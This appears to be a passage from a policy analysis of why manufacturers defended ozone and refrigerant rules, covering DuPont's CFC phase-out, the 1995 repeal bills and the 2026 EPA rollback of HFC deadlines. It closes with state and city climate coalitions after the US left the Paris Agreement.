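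The strongest evidence that science changed the industry's position comes from March 1988. In the weeks between DuPont's refusal to the senators and its decision to stop production, the economics of CFCs had not obviously changed, but the evidence of ozone loss had become much worse. A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody that week had discussed the financial effect. That may be true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes. Its managers also expected the findings to bring stricter rules. One vice-president argued that other producers would soon announce their own withdrawal and that DuPont should go first and get the credit. A manager at ICI saw no great change in DuPont's position.

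The three explanations are hard to separate because the science also created the threat of regulation, and that threat made the substitutes profitable. Regulation and the fear of it seem to best explain the timing in 1986, and the new findings explain the timing in 1988. Profit explains why so little resistance remained once DuPont's managers decided that controls were coming.

Falkner doubts that the chemical companies ran the process. He agrees that they strongly influenced what governments believed was technically possible, since governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves. DuPont's endorsement of a complete phase-out in 1988 made it much harder to argue that one was impossible. But he points out that business was divided, and that producers had little power over customers who could find another solution.

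| Use of CFCs | What the chemical companies proposed | What users adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans in Europe | HCFC-22 | Hydrocarbons, which turned out cheaper than HCFCs |
| Cleaning electronics | A replacement for CFC-113, still under development | Water-based cleaning, or processes that needed no cleaning |
| Household refrigerators in Germany | HFC-134a | Hydrocarbons, in 90 percent of the market by 1996 |
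| Large commercial refrigeration | HCFCs and HFCs | HCFCs and HFCs |

HCFCs are chemical relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone, while HFCs contain no chlorine and do not damage it. Hydrocarbons are simple fuels, such as butane, that many suppliers can sell. Electronics firms had called CFC-113 essential, and US military purchasing rules required CFC solvents. Yet world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, before the chemical companies had a replacement ready. Customers had decided not to wait for one, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

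Hoechst, the largest German producer, also fits Falkner's account better than an explanation based on profit alone. In 1989 it announced that it would stop producing CFCs by 1995. It was already moving out of low-profit bulk chemicals, and CFCs made up only 0.5 percent of its turnover, too little to justify the bad publicity from Greenpeace's campaign against it.

### Did the treaty create this interest or find it waiting?

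DuPont changed its position a year before the protocol existed, so the signed treaty can't have caused the change. Poor margins on CFCs, a list of possible substitutes and a grievance against European competitors must already have been there for negotiators to use. The earlier aerosol ban had produced much of this. It had made CFCs less profitable in the United States and given American producers a reason to want international rules, although the officials who wrote it had intended neither effect. This is a good example of policy feedback, but from a national rule rather than a treaty.

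However, governments had agreed on a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985, and the industry knew in 1986 that they might add binding limits to it. A company that prepares for a treaty it expects is also responding to that treaty. The sequence weakens, but does not disprove, the claim that the agreement created DuPont's interest.

The evidence is better for the period after governments signed the treaty in September 1987. Atochem and other reluctant producers soon accepted it, and thirteen companies from around the world began jointly testing the safety of alternatives. Falkner reports that DuPont's research spending on substitutes rose to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. By 1993 the company put its total investment in alternatives at over $500 million. After spending that much, DuPont would have faced a serious loss if cheap CFCs had returned.

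DuPont's lobbying also changed. In January 1990 it testified that moving the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects industry warnings about regulation. But in 1991 its executives encouraged the head of the EPA to speed up the timetable. President George H. W. Bush announced in 1992 that American production would end by 31 December 1995, six months before the date DuPont had called disruptive. He needed no new legislation because the 1990 law allowed his administration to move the date, according to the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1992).

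New findings about ozone over the Arctic also contributed to this change, so investment may not fully explain it. But the company that had organised resistance to controls in 1980 was now building plants whose value depended on those controls. The commercial interest in controls was weak when the treaty was agreed, and the investments that followed made it much stronger.

### The repeal bills of 1995

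In January 1995 the Republicans took control of both houses of Congress, promising to reduce federal regulation. Tom DeLay of Texas, one of their leaders, soon introduced *H.R. 475* (1995) in the House. Its single operative sentence would have repealed Title VI of the Clean Air Act, which contained the American ozone rules. The United States would have remained a member of the Montreal Protocol but lost the main law it used to comply. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported that a second bill, from John Doolittle of California, would have postponed the CFC ban from the start of 1996 to 1 January 2000.

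The House Science Committee's energy and environment subcommittee held a hearing on 20 September 1995, a little over three months before the ban was due. The chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, focused on whether the science justified the earlier date. *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, describes his argument that a faulty NASA press release about a possible ozone hole over the northern hemisphere had scared the government into acting. Robert Watson, a White House science official who helped lead the international ozone assessments, replied that the release contained no error and that hundreds of scientists had prepared and reviewed the assessments.

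Kevin Fay testified for the industry. His organisation, renamed the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, had about 250 members. He admitted that in 1980 they had expected science to disprove the ozone theory, and said they had changed their minds after taking part in an international assessment in 1986. He told the subcommittee that the scientific basis for the phase-out was credible and that the industry had moved quickly enough to make the earlier phase-out date possible.

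The House Committee on Science's *Summary of Activities of the Committee on Science* (1997) reports that Fay also called further restrictions on chemicals such as HCFCs unnecessary. He wanted better enforcement against illegal imports and a completed phase-out in developing countries. He also asked Congress to remove the tax on CFCs because he thought the black market would then fade. The industry defended the ban because its members had invested in complying with it, but it opposed stricter limits on the products they had invested in.

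In a letter to Senator John Chafee dated the day before the hearing, the Alliance again combined support for the treaty with its members' commercial interests. The Congressional Record (1995) prints the letter in full with a list of members that includes DuPont, AlliedSignal, ICI's American subsidiary, Ford, General Motors and the air-conditioning company Carrier. The Alliance urged Congress to pay the American contribution to the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries give up CFCs, and said the United States should not "renege" on its obligation. It said the industry had invested several billion dollars in alternatives. It also asked Congress to make sure that the fund did not put American technologies at a disadvantage and that nobody used the money to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs.

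On 26 September the Senate voted to allow, but not require, the EPA to spend up to $100 million on the fund and on voluntary energy-saving programmes. Chafee, a Republican, reminded his party that Ronald Reagan's administration had signed the protocol. Joe Biden of Delaware, DuPont's home state, said that American makers of alternatives would suffer if the country stopped paying, though he spoke longer about skin cancer. Other senators might have supported the fund without any letter from industry.

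Neither House bill became law. The Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, published an account by a former committee staff member who attended the hearing. He called Fay's testimony the "final blow" to the exercise and wrote that the legislation "went nowhere". However, neither his account nor the committee's summary shows that any legislator changed position because of the testimony. The House had referred H.R. 475 to the Commerce Committee, not the Science Committee. The House Committee on Commerce's *Clean Air Act amendments* (1996) records a separate hearing on the ozone rules, held on 1 August 1995.

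The bills faced other obstacles. President Clinton could have vetoed them, and the EPA's Mary Nichols testified in favour of the faster phase-out. Chafee and other Senate Republicans supported the treaty, and repeal would have put the United States in breach of it. Most bills also die in committee whatever their merits, and these had to pass by the end of the year to stop a change that factories had spent years preparing for.

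The hearing does show that the chemical industry was not asking for repeal. The case against the ban came mostly from legislators, sceptical scientists and policy institutes. A researcher from one of those institutes estimated that the earlier date would cost Americans an extra $2 billion a year in repairs to car air conditioners. Costs spread across millions of drivers seldom produce an organised campaign, whereas in 1980 the producers and the largest users would have paid for one themselves.

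The treaty threatened farmers who used methyl bromide, however, because they had nothing to replace it, and they did not become its defenders. They fumigated soil and crops with this pesticide, which also destroys ozone, and the United States planned to phase it out too. An entomologist from Louisiana told the hearing that a ban would cost growers of 21 crops in five states $1.5 billion, and that a substitute would take ten years or more to develop. The EPA was already working on an exemption for farm uses that had no alternative.

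The Alliance continued to support the treaty after the 1995 dispute. *Alliance Urges Continued Support for Montreal Protocol* (ACHR News, 2002) reports that the Alliance urged the George W. Bush administration and the treaty's other members to keep to the agreed course. By then, the Alliance's members had no CFC business left to protect at home, but they could still lose sales abroad if other countries fell behind.

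### The cost of such allies

DuPont supported the treaty while planning to replace CFCs with other harmful chemicals. It expected HCFCs, which also damage ozone, to meet as much as 40 percent of the future demand for CFCs. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that one of them, HCFC-22, might soon prove unacceptable, but chemical companies expanded its production. When environmental groups proposed restricting HCFCs, DuPont argued that the mere possibility of regulation would discourage investment and keep customers on CFCs for longer. Congress imposed limits in 1990 over DuPont's objections.

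Companies that had invested in different substitutes wanted different rules. ICI had put more of its money into HFCs and told the British government that an early switch to them was possible. DuPont and Atochem were expanding production of both HFCs and HCFCs. Falkner connects this with a near reversal of positions in the treaty talks of the early 1990s, when most European governments pressed for an early end to some HCFCs and the United States, which had once led the campaign against CFCs, was more cautious. France, Atochem's home country, did not join the European push. HFCs are safe for ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so using them to protect the ozone layer made global warming worse.

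Companies that defend one substitute can also keep out a better one. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, which don't harm ozone and do very little harm to the climate. Germany's main manufacturers campaigned against the design, then adopted it when customers wanted it. In the United States, safety rules on flammable refrigerants effectively kept such refrigerators off the market. Manufacturers there had already chosen HFC-134a and had no reason to reconsider.

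The worst incentive involved HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Carbon markets in the 2000s counted a tonne of HFC-23 as warming the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol allowed factories in developing countries to earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Companies in richer countries could buy these credits to meet their own targets. A factory might produce 30 kilograms of HFC-23 for each tonne of HCFC-22 and earn about 350 credits by burning it. At an illustrative €10 each, the credits were worth €3,500, often more than the tonne of HCFC-22 sold for, and burning the gas cost very little.

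A factory could therefore gain by making HCFC-22 that nobody needed, or by running its process badly so that it produced more HFC-23 as a by-product. To prevent this, the scheme's managers excluded new factories and capped the HFC-23 that could earn credits for each tonne of HCFC-22, but existing factories still had a reason to produce as much as the rules allowed. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013. The fault lay in the climate treaty's payments, not in the ozone treaty, but it gave producers of an ozone-damaging chemical a reason to keep making it while the ozone treaty's members were trying to phase it out.

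Supporters of the Montreal Protocol reply that its members later restricted these chemicals too. Benedick (2005), who had been the protocol's chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that the list of controlled chemicals had grown from 8 to more than 90. Those additions included HCFCs in 1992, and the Kigali Amendment added HFCs in 2016.

The reply is mostly persuasive. HCFC-123, one of the substitutes that DuPont defended, has less than 2 percent of the ozone-depleting power of the CFC it competed with. A few extra years of such chemicals did far less damage than the same years of CFCs would have, and the producers could accept later limits because they usually had another product to sell. The delay still did harm where an alternative already existed. By 1996, nine out of ten new household refrigerators in Germany used hydrocarbons, while American factories still used HFC-134a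 in theirs.

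## Do manufacturers still defend the refrigerant rules when a government loosens them?

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs because of their effect on the climate. Developed countries must cut their production and consumption of these refrigerants by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries have until the 2040s to make similar cuts. From 2033, members may not trade HFCs with countries that have not ratified the amendment.

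In May 2026 the American government loosened some of the rules that implement the amendment. Manufacturers had already built product lines around those rules, and their trade associations went to court to restore the rules. The ozone repeal bills of 1995 had needed a vote in Congress, but an agency could loosen these rules on its own.

### A law that manufacturers wanted

Congress put HFC limits into American law before the United States joined the amendment, by passing the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020. President Trump signed the act in the last weeks of his first term. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour.

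The equipment makers' association, the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), lobbied for both. So did the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, which had defended the CFC ban in 1995. In 2018 the two groups published a study they had commissioned from JMS Consulting and Inforum, an economics group at the University of Maryland. The economists forecast that joining the amendment would add 33,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2027 and raise the industry's exports by $5 billion. The forecast depends heavily on how much business they assumed American firms would otherwise lose, and the associations had an obvious interest in a large number. But it shows what the associations hoped to gain. American companies had developed many of the substitutes, and a worldwide limit on HFCs would bring them customers. These companies are scattered across the country, and *EPA's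 HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) connects this with the law's unusual support in both parties.

Free-market groups such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute warned that the limits would make cooling more expensive. Some Republican senators objected that the amendment treated China as a developing country and gave it more time.

Heating, Air-conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International (HARDI), which represents wholesalers, had backed the AIM Act. But in December 2021 it sued the EPA over its new HFC rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cooling and Heating Groups Sue EPA for ‘Overreach’ in HFC Rule* (2021). It said the agency had exceeded its powers and would raise costs for wholesalers and contractors.

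### A fixed cap and flexible deadlines

The AIM Act caps the total supply of HFCs. *Not Cool*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that is suing the EPA, puts the current cap on production and imports at 60 percent of the historical baseline. The cap will fall to 30 percent in 2029 and 15 percent in 2036. Congress wrote those steps into the statute, so the EPA cannot change them.

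A separate part of the act, on equipment that uses HFCs, provides that the EPA "may by rule restrict" them in particular uses, which leaves the decision to the agency. The agency first used this power in October 2023, when it set limits for more than 40 kinds of product and equipment, mostly with deadlines between 2025 and 2028. The limits apply to a refrigerant's global warming potential, the warming a kilogram of it causes compared with a kilogram of carbon dioxide. R-404A, an HFC blend common in older supermarkets, has a value of about 3,900. The 2023 rule set a limit of 150 for large new supermarket systems and 300 for small ones. Owners could keep repairing and refilling existing systems.

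The deadlines help keep demand in line with the shrinking supply. A supermarket system lasts for many years and can leak up to a fifth of its refrigerant each year, so every new HFC system adds to future demand for refills. An older store whose system holds 3,000 pounds of refrigerant and leaks 600 pounds a year would spend $9,000 a year on refills at an illustrative price of $15 a pound. If new stores kept installing HFC systems and pushed the price up by 20 percent, the older store would pay another $1,800 a year. People refilling home air conditioners would face the same higher price.

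### What the EPA changed in May 2026

EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) contains the new rule, which took effect on 27 July. It left the supply cap and American membership of the Kigali Amendment alone, and changed these deadlines:

| New equipment | Limit or deadline under the 2023 rule | Limit or deadline under the 2026 rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket systems | 150 or 300 from January 2027 | 1,400 from January 2027, then 150 or 300 from January 2032 | 5 years |
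| Remote condensing units, which cool display cases and cold rooms in shops | 150 or 300 from January 2026 | 1,400 until January 2032, then 150 or 300 | 6 years |
| Cold-storage warehouses | 150 or 300 from January 2026 | 700 until January 2032, then 150 or 300 | 6 years |
| Cooling equipment for making semiconductors, with up to 100 pounds of refrigerant | January 2026 or 2028 | January 2030 | 2 or 4 years |
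| Laboratory centrifuges and shakers | January 2026 | January 2028 | 2 years |
| Home air conditioners made in or imported into the United States before 2025 | Install before January 2026 | No deadline | Unlimited |

The EPA also exempted more of the shipping containers that carry deep-frozen cargo such as blood plasma. It let supermarkets expand an existing system's cooling capacity by up to 15 percent without meeting the limits for new systems.

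The EPA estimated that the changes would save equipment owners $976 million between 2026 and 2050, discounted at 3 percent a year, or $56 million annually. The savings would come from buying and running cheaper equipment. The EPA also listed several costs without estimating their dollar value, including higher HFC prices for other users, losses for manufacturers and the effects of any extra emissions. The White House had told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law required it.

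NRDC calculates that the savings would cut a family of four's grocery bill by about three cents a month. It divided the discounted total by 25 years, which understates the annual figure. The EPA's annual figure of $56 million gives about five cents, if supermarkets pass on all the savings. Higher refrigerant prices could easily cancel a gain this small. NRDC reports that the EPA's own analysis projects HFC demand exceeding supply by 28 percent in 2029 and prices rising by a further 12 to 24 percent. In the rule, the EPA accepted that prices would probably rise but said it was unclear how much of the increase would come from the delay and how much from the cap.

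The effect on the climate is also disputed. According to NRDC, the EPA estimated extra emissions equal to 68 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. The agency argues that the cap will force other users to cut back, so total emissions will rise by less. NRDC expects smugglers to meet much of the extra demand, as they did when CFCs became scarce.

Some of the government's claims for the rule are hard to believe. In its fact sheet *Final Rule* (2026), EPA said the changes had safeguarded more than 350,000 skilled jobs, but it did not explain the number. It also said that grocery stores could not have afforded equipment to store perishable food under the old deadlines, but those deadlines did not require any store to replace a working system.

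### The manufacturers sue

The rule appeared in the official register on 26 May, and within a month two groups of trade associations had challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Climate Litigation Database's *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA* lists the filings. HARDI and two contractors' associations sued on 24 June over the rule's provisions on supermarkets, remote condensing units and cold storage. AHRI and the Alliance sued the next day over only the first two. NRDC sued on 20 July, and 18 states, the District of Columbia and New York City sued on 21 July.

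Manufacturers had warned the EPA what a delay would cost them. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket systems that run on carbon dioxide, said it had tripled its workforce at a factory in Georgia and hired in Virginia and Iowa to be ready for the original dates. Lennox said it had raw materials worth millions of dollars that it would not need if customers cancelled their orders. The Alliance's director, John Hurst, a former Lennox executive, told Chemnick that the government was "rewarding the companies that did not invest".

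One manufacturer, which the EPA did not name, said the proposal had confused its customers even before the rule was final. It stopped hiring production workers, let its hourly workforce shrink by about 10 percent and closed for the last two weeks of 2025. It also had tens of millions of dollars' worth of raw materials on hand. These figures all come from companies with a reason to exaggerate their losses, and the EPA said it lacked the data to quantify those losses. But it agreed that American manufacturers might find it difficult to recover their investments.

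American law requires an agency that reverses a policy to consider the "reliance interests" of those who acted on the old one, including by making such investments, but the agency may still change course. The EPA answered that the new rule did not stop manufacturers from selling the equipment they had designed. That is true, but they had expected that every new store would have to meet the limits, and they must now compete with cheaper systems from companies that never redesigned theirs. The EPA expects at least 20 percent of the supermarket market to switch well before 2032, which leaves much of it open to those companies.

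The trade associations also argue that the rule took effect too soon. Under the AIM Act, no rule under this part of the law may take effect until a year after the EPA issues "the applicable rule". The EPA gave 60 days' notice. It interprets "the applicable rule" as the 2023 rule that first imposed the limits, so a later rule loosening them does not have to wait. Critics reply that Congress wrote "no rule" and made no exception for rules that loosen limits.

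The states have a different interest in the case. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Challenges Trump Administration Rule that Weakens Greenhouse Gas Regulations* (2026) frames the claim around climate and mentions a week of wildfire smoke. *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that California's attorney general did much the same. States and environmental groups with those concerns would probably have sued even if no one had built a factory. The trade associations are better evidence for the theory, because what they defend closely matches their members' investments.

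PHCC, a plumbing and heating contractors' association, and its partners went to court against the delays that threatened new products, but they supported the delay that let wholesalers sell old stock. Wholesalers still had unsold home air conditioners that used R-410A, an HFC blend above the new limit, and the deadline in the 2023 rule would have made those units very hard to sell. The associations had campaigned to end that deadline, and they welcomed its removal in the statement announcing their suit (PHCC, 2026).

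From the start, industry asked for both weaker and stricter versions of the 2023 rule. Of the four formal petitions to reconsider it, two sought relief, one from a container manufacturer and one from the semiconductor industry. A chemical manufacturer and a group of trade associations filed the others, which asked the EPA to make the rule stricter. The rule let homeowners replace a broken outdoor unit with a new one that used R-410A, and the latter two petitioners feared that this would keep old systems running for decades. This had already happened with R-22, an HCFC. After the EPA restricted new equipment charged with R-22 in 2010, manufacturers shipped outdoor units empty and contractors filled them on site. One commenter estimated that more than 15 percent of installed air conditioners and heat pumps still use R-22. The EPA agreed in 2024 to reconsider all four petitions. In 2026 it granted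 the two requests for relief and refused the two for stricter rules, saying that homeowners should be free to choose the cheaper repair.

### Grocers, cold storage and Alta Refrigeration

The grocers had their own reasons to organise. Their trade association wrote to the EPA in February 2025 that the 2023 rule left them few good choices. Systems that run on carbon dioxide cost more to buy, need specially trained technicians and work less efficiently in hot weather. One commenter estimated that these systems use 20 percent more electricity in the south-eastern states. Other substitutes are mildly flammable, and some local building codes still barred them. Retailers also feared that governments might later restrict some of the new refrigerants as "forever chemicals", which would force them to switch again. With profit margins of 1 or 2 percent, they could hardly afford to choose the wrong system.

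These costs are real, but the case for a nationwide five-year delay is weaker. Commenters reported that about 4,100 American stores had carbon dioxide systems by December 2024, including some in warm places, and that 49 states had formally accepted the mildly flammable refrigerants in some way. The EPA did not deny that substitutes were available, but argued that equipment, technicians and code approvals were unevenly spread, so some stores needed longer. A few manufacturers and suppliers had offered a compromise. Solstice Advanced Materials, which makes substitutes, suggested shorter extensions, and other commenters proposed 2029, when the supply cap falls. The EPA said two more years would not be enough.

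Not all grocers wanted the delay. NRDC describes those who fought the old deadlines as a small minority led by Kroger and Piggly Wiggly. NRDC, a party to the litigation, has a reason to present them that way, but several large chains had announced they would switch anyway. Manufacturers weren't united either. *States, Cities Sue EPA Over Refrigerant Relief* (2026), from the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, quotes one of the association's directors in favour of "realistic timelines" and flexibility in replacing equipment. The association's members presumably include many companies that buy cooling equipment and some that make it.

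In a 2023 survey, more than 90 percent of American cold-storage refrigeration systems already used ammonia or carbon dioxide, both of which met the strict limits. Yet on 6 March 2025 a new trade association asked the EPA to raise the limit to 700, citing deaths and evacuations caused by ammonia leaks. It wanted to use R-513A, a blend that doesn't burn and is much less toxic than ammonia. Six days later, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2023 rule.

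Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia company that makes and installs industrial systems, had built its product around R-513A. ALTA Refrigeration (2025) told California's air regulator that it needed more time to redesign its systems for the state's limit of 150. In August 2025, Vice President Vance and EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin toured Alta's plant, and EPA (2025) used the visit to argue for relief for cold storage.

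In July 2026, Alta and the Coalition for the Use of Safe and Efficient Refrigerants asked the court to let them help defend the new rule against the manufacturers. Eight days later, they challenged the part of the rule on cold storage, even though Alta had gotten most of what it wanted. Alta complains that the rollback did not go far enough, according to *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026). They are probably challenging the return of the strict limit in 2032, since the EPA had refused requests to keep the limit at 700 permanently.

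Alta, too, is protecting a sunk investment. It designed and sold a product that the 2023 rule would have shut out of new warehouses. Hillphoenix, similarly, hired workers for a market that the 2026 rule postponed. Sunk investment gives a company a reason to defend whichever rule protects that investment. This helps an agreement only if more of the industry's money, or the money of its better-connected companies, has gone into products that the agreement favours.

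### Why the manufacturers could not stop it

The manufacturers noticed the threat early, organised and paid for lawyers, but they lacked leverage over the officials who decided. The supermarkets opposing them were also organised, like the ten retail chains in the Norland example, and had an argument that interested voters. President Trump had promised to bring down the cost of living, and grocery executives stood beside him at the White House when he announced the change. Shoppers were unlikely to organise over five cents a month, but the president was looking for ways to talk about food prices and took up the issue.

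Manufacturers had supported both the supply cap and the equipment deadlines, but their support made less difference than the wording of the statute. The EPA could not change the cap, but the statute said only that the agency "may" set equipment deadlines, so it was free to move them if it gave adequate reasons. This suggests that mandatory wording would have protected the deadlines too.

The industry's progress in converting probably mattered too. By November 2025, according to HARDI, 90 percent of the home air-conditioning market had moved to equipment with the new refrigerants. Some commenters asked the EPA to let manufacturers make new R-410A systems for homes again. The EPA declined because it had not proposed such a change, and noted that American manufacturers were already supplying the replacements. It did give supermarkets a five-year delay, and one commenter said that under 6 percent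 of food stores had carbon dioxide systems. This fits the idea that repeal becomes less attractive once buyers have switched. Cold storage fits less well, because the EPA loosened that limit even though nearly all warehouses could meet it. But warehouse owners had little to lose from the change, so they had little reason to oppose it.

The manufacturers may still win their case. On 18 August, industry groups asked the court to speed it up, warning that their objection to the 60-day notice could otherwise become moot. Even if the law required a year's wait, that year would end in May 2027. The proposed timetable would allow arguments by December and a ruling as early as 2027 (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). The litigation was still under way in November 2026.

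A victory on the broader argument could restore the 2023 deadlines, but not the orders that customers cancelled in the meantime. The EPA could also try again to loosen the deadlines, with a fuller explanation. An investor deciding whether to build a factory would want to know that the deadline will hold, and the chance to sue after it changes is a poor substitute. Hillphoenix and its competitors may get more help from the supply cap, which will fall by half in 2029. The EPA expects some stores to switch before they have to as HFCs become scarcer and more expensive.

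## What did states, cities and companies achieve after the United States left the Paris Agreement?

Unlike refrigerant makers, American supporters of the Paris Agreement had no federal statute to defend, because Congress never wrote into law the Obama administration's promise to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. So after President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, the agreement's most prominent defenders were governors and mayors, many of whom already had climate policies.

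### The coalitions of 2017

The governors of Washington, New York and California founded the U.S. Climate Alliance on the day the United States announced its withdrawal. The alliance is a subnational coalition, a group of states, cities or other bodies below the national government that pledges to act on an international goal. Its members adopted the national target of cutting emissions by 26 to 28 percent. According to the Governor of Virginia, they have since promised a cut of 50 to 52 percent, the same range as the Biden administration's national target for 2030.

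The U.S. Climate Alliance's *2025 Annual Report Executive Summary* (2025) counts two dozen governors as members, representing nearly 55 percent of the American population and 60 percent of the economy. In March 2026, the group's home page gave slightly lower shares of 54 and 57 percent. Membership belongs to the governor, so each new governor has to decide whether to join. New Jersey had been in the Alliance since 2018, and U.S. Climate Alliance (2026) announced in March that its new governor, Mikie Sherrill, had joined.

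We Are Still In was larger and looser. Nearly 4,000 states, cities, companies, universities, tribes and religious groups signed its declaration of support for the agreement's goals, and each decided for itself what to do. America's Pledge, which former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg and California governor Jerry Brown started in 2017, added up the commitments made by others and estimated their effect on emissions. A later coalition, America Is All In, continues the work of both. California governor Gavin Newsom became its co-chair in 2025, shortly before he took on the same role at the Alliance (Governor of California, 2025).

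By 2020, the states and cities with such commitments accounted for 65 percent of the population and 68 percent of economic output, but only 51 percent of emissions. For each dollar of output, they emitted about half as much as the rest of the country. Places that already had cleaner economies were the most willing to promise more cuts, so it is hard to tell what the promises themselves achieved.

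### What a state can do without Washington

American states can require electric utilities to buy renewable power, and some run carbon markets. They can also sue the federal government when it weakens a national rule, as 18 did over refrigerants. Cities write building codes and buy buses, and companies can choose where their electricity comes from. All three can publish their emissions.

States, cities and companies can't join the Paris Agreement, submit a target on the country's behalf, or bind an unwilling state. The Constitution forbids states from making treaties, and its Compact Clause requires Congress to approve any "agreement or compact" between a state and a foreign government. Read literally, the clause would cover almost any cross-border arrangement, but since 1893 the Supreme Court has required approval for agreements between states only if they could increase the states' power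 at the federal government's expense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on States’ Power over Foreign Affairs* (2022). Lower courts have mostly applied the same test to agreements with foreign governments, and states seldom ask Congress for approval.

When the Alliance was new, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment argued that it probably needed no consent as long as its promises were as non-binding as those in the Paris Agreement. A binding commitment to other states would have been legally riskier. But non-binding promises also make the Alliance weak, because a governor who misses the target faces no penalty from the others.

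Courts can also strike down a state law because it interferes with national policy. The Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state contracts with companies doing business in Burma, because the president could not lift the restrictions and so had less to offer Burma in negotiations.

The Trump administration tried a similar argument against California. California and Quebec each cap emissions and issue permits for them. They linked their markets under a 2013 deal (Lincoln Daily News, *court rules that California work with Quebec on CO2 market is constitutional*), so a factory in one could use a permit from the other. In October 2019 the federal government sued, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Lawsuit Against State of California* accused the state of having "veered outside of its proper constitutional lane". Government lawyers said that California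 was pursuing its own foreign policy and obstructing the planned withdrawal from Paris (Legal Planet, *Trump Administration's Court Challenge to California-Quebec Cap-and-Trade Agreement Again Rejected*, 2020).

A federal judge rejected every claim against California's cap-and-trade link with Quebec. In March 2020 he held that the link was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent, and in July he rejected the foreign policy argument. NRDC's *Court Upholds California’s Coordination with Quebec to Cut Climate Pollution* quotes his finding that the government had "no concrete evidence" that the link interfered with the president's search for a better deal. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec Surviving Constitutional Scrutiny* warned that if California lost at the Supreme Court, hundreds of other cross-border agreements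 could be in doubt.

### How much did they cut emissions?

In 2020, researchers within America's Pledge, funded by Bloomberg Philanthropies, published a forecast. They surveyed all 50 states, the 285 largest cities and a set of companies. For each sector, they estimated what would happen with no new policy, then added the effect of each measure and removed overlaps. For example, if a state requires half its electricity to be renewable and a city in that state promises the same, the city's promise adds nothing. They then put the totals into a model of the American energy system and economy. For measures already in place, they counted a promise to cut emissions only if it was backed by something binding.

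| What the researchers assumed | US emissions in 2030, compared with 2005 |
|---|---|
| Federal, state, city and company measures already in place | 25% lower (range 21–29%) |
| Willing states, cities and companies do much more, with no new federal policy | Up to 37% lower |
| The same, plus new federal laws and rules | 49% lower (range 46–52%) |

The 25 percent is a forecast for the whole country, so it would be a mistake to credit it to the coalitions. It includes the effects of federal rules and of every coal plant closure that utilities had announced, whatever the reason. National emissions had already fallen by about 12 percent since 2005. The 37 percent assumes that the leading states would all be about as ambitious as California and New York, and that a second group would move towards them. It is an estimate of what might be possible with much more political support than the coalitions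 had.

An earlier forecast gives a rough measure of what state and local action added. In 2017 the Rhodium Group, a research firm, expected emissions in 2030 to be 14 to 19 percent below the 2005 level. The cut predicted in the 2020 forecast was 6 to 11 percentage points larger, and the researchers thought this was mainly because they had counted state and city measures more completely and had included newer commitments. But counting old laws more completely doesn't cut emissions, and many of these laws would have existed even if Trump had stayed in the agreement, so the coalitions' own contribution was probably well below 6 points. The researchers had poor data on what companies were doing, so they may have missed some cuts.

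The Alliance's own figures are even harder to interpret. The U.S. Climate Alliance's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) puts members' net emissions 24 percent below 2005 levels and their combined economic output 34 percent higher, and reports a 45 percent cut in carbon pollution from electricity between 2005 and 2023. But the Alliance was not founded until 2017. If members merely matched the national decline of about 1 percent a year until then, half of the 24 percent cut came before any of them joined. U.S. Climate Alliance (2025) also counts more than 2,300 climate actions by members since the launch, but the count does not show which of them governors would have taken anyway. Part of the apparent progress also comes from revised data. The Alliance now puts the cut for 2022 at 21 percent, more than it first reported.

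A fairer test would compare states that joined with similar states that didn't, before and after 2017. Even then, it would be hard to isolate the effect of joining, because states often elect governors who want to join at about the same time as legislators who want to pass climate laws.

### The return in 2021 and the second exit

The United States' first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement lasted only 107 days. Trump gave formal notice on 4 November 2019, the first day the agreement allowed it, and the country left a year later. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, President Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021.

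The second withdrawal has already lasted longer than the first. Trump ordered it on the first day of his new term, and it took effect in January 2026. Friedman notes in *The United States officially leaves the Paris Climate Agreement* that no other country has left the agreement. Iran, Libya and Yemen never joined. The United States is also due to leave the parent treaty, the 1992 climate convention, in February 2027. Carbon Brief explains in *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* that a country that leaves the convention also leaves the agreements made under it. The next president who wants to return will therefore need to rejoin both, whereas Biden had to rejoin only the Paris Agreement.

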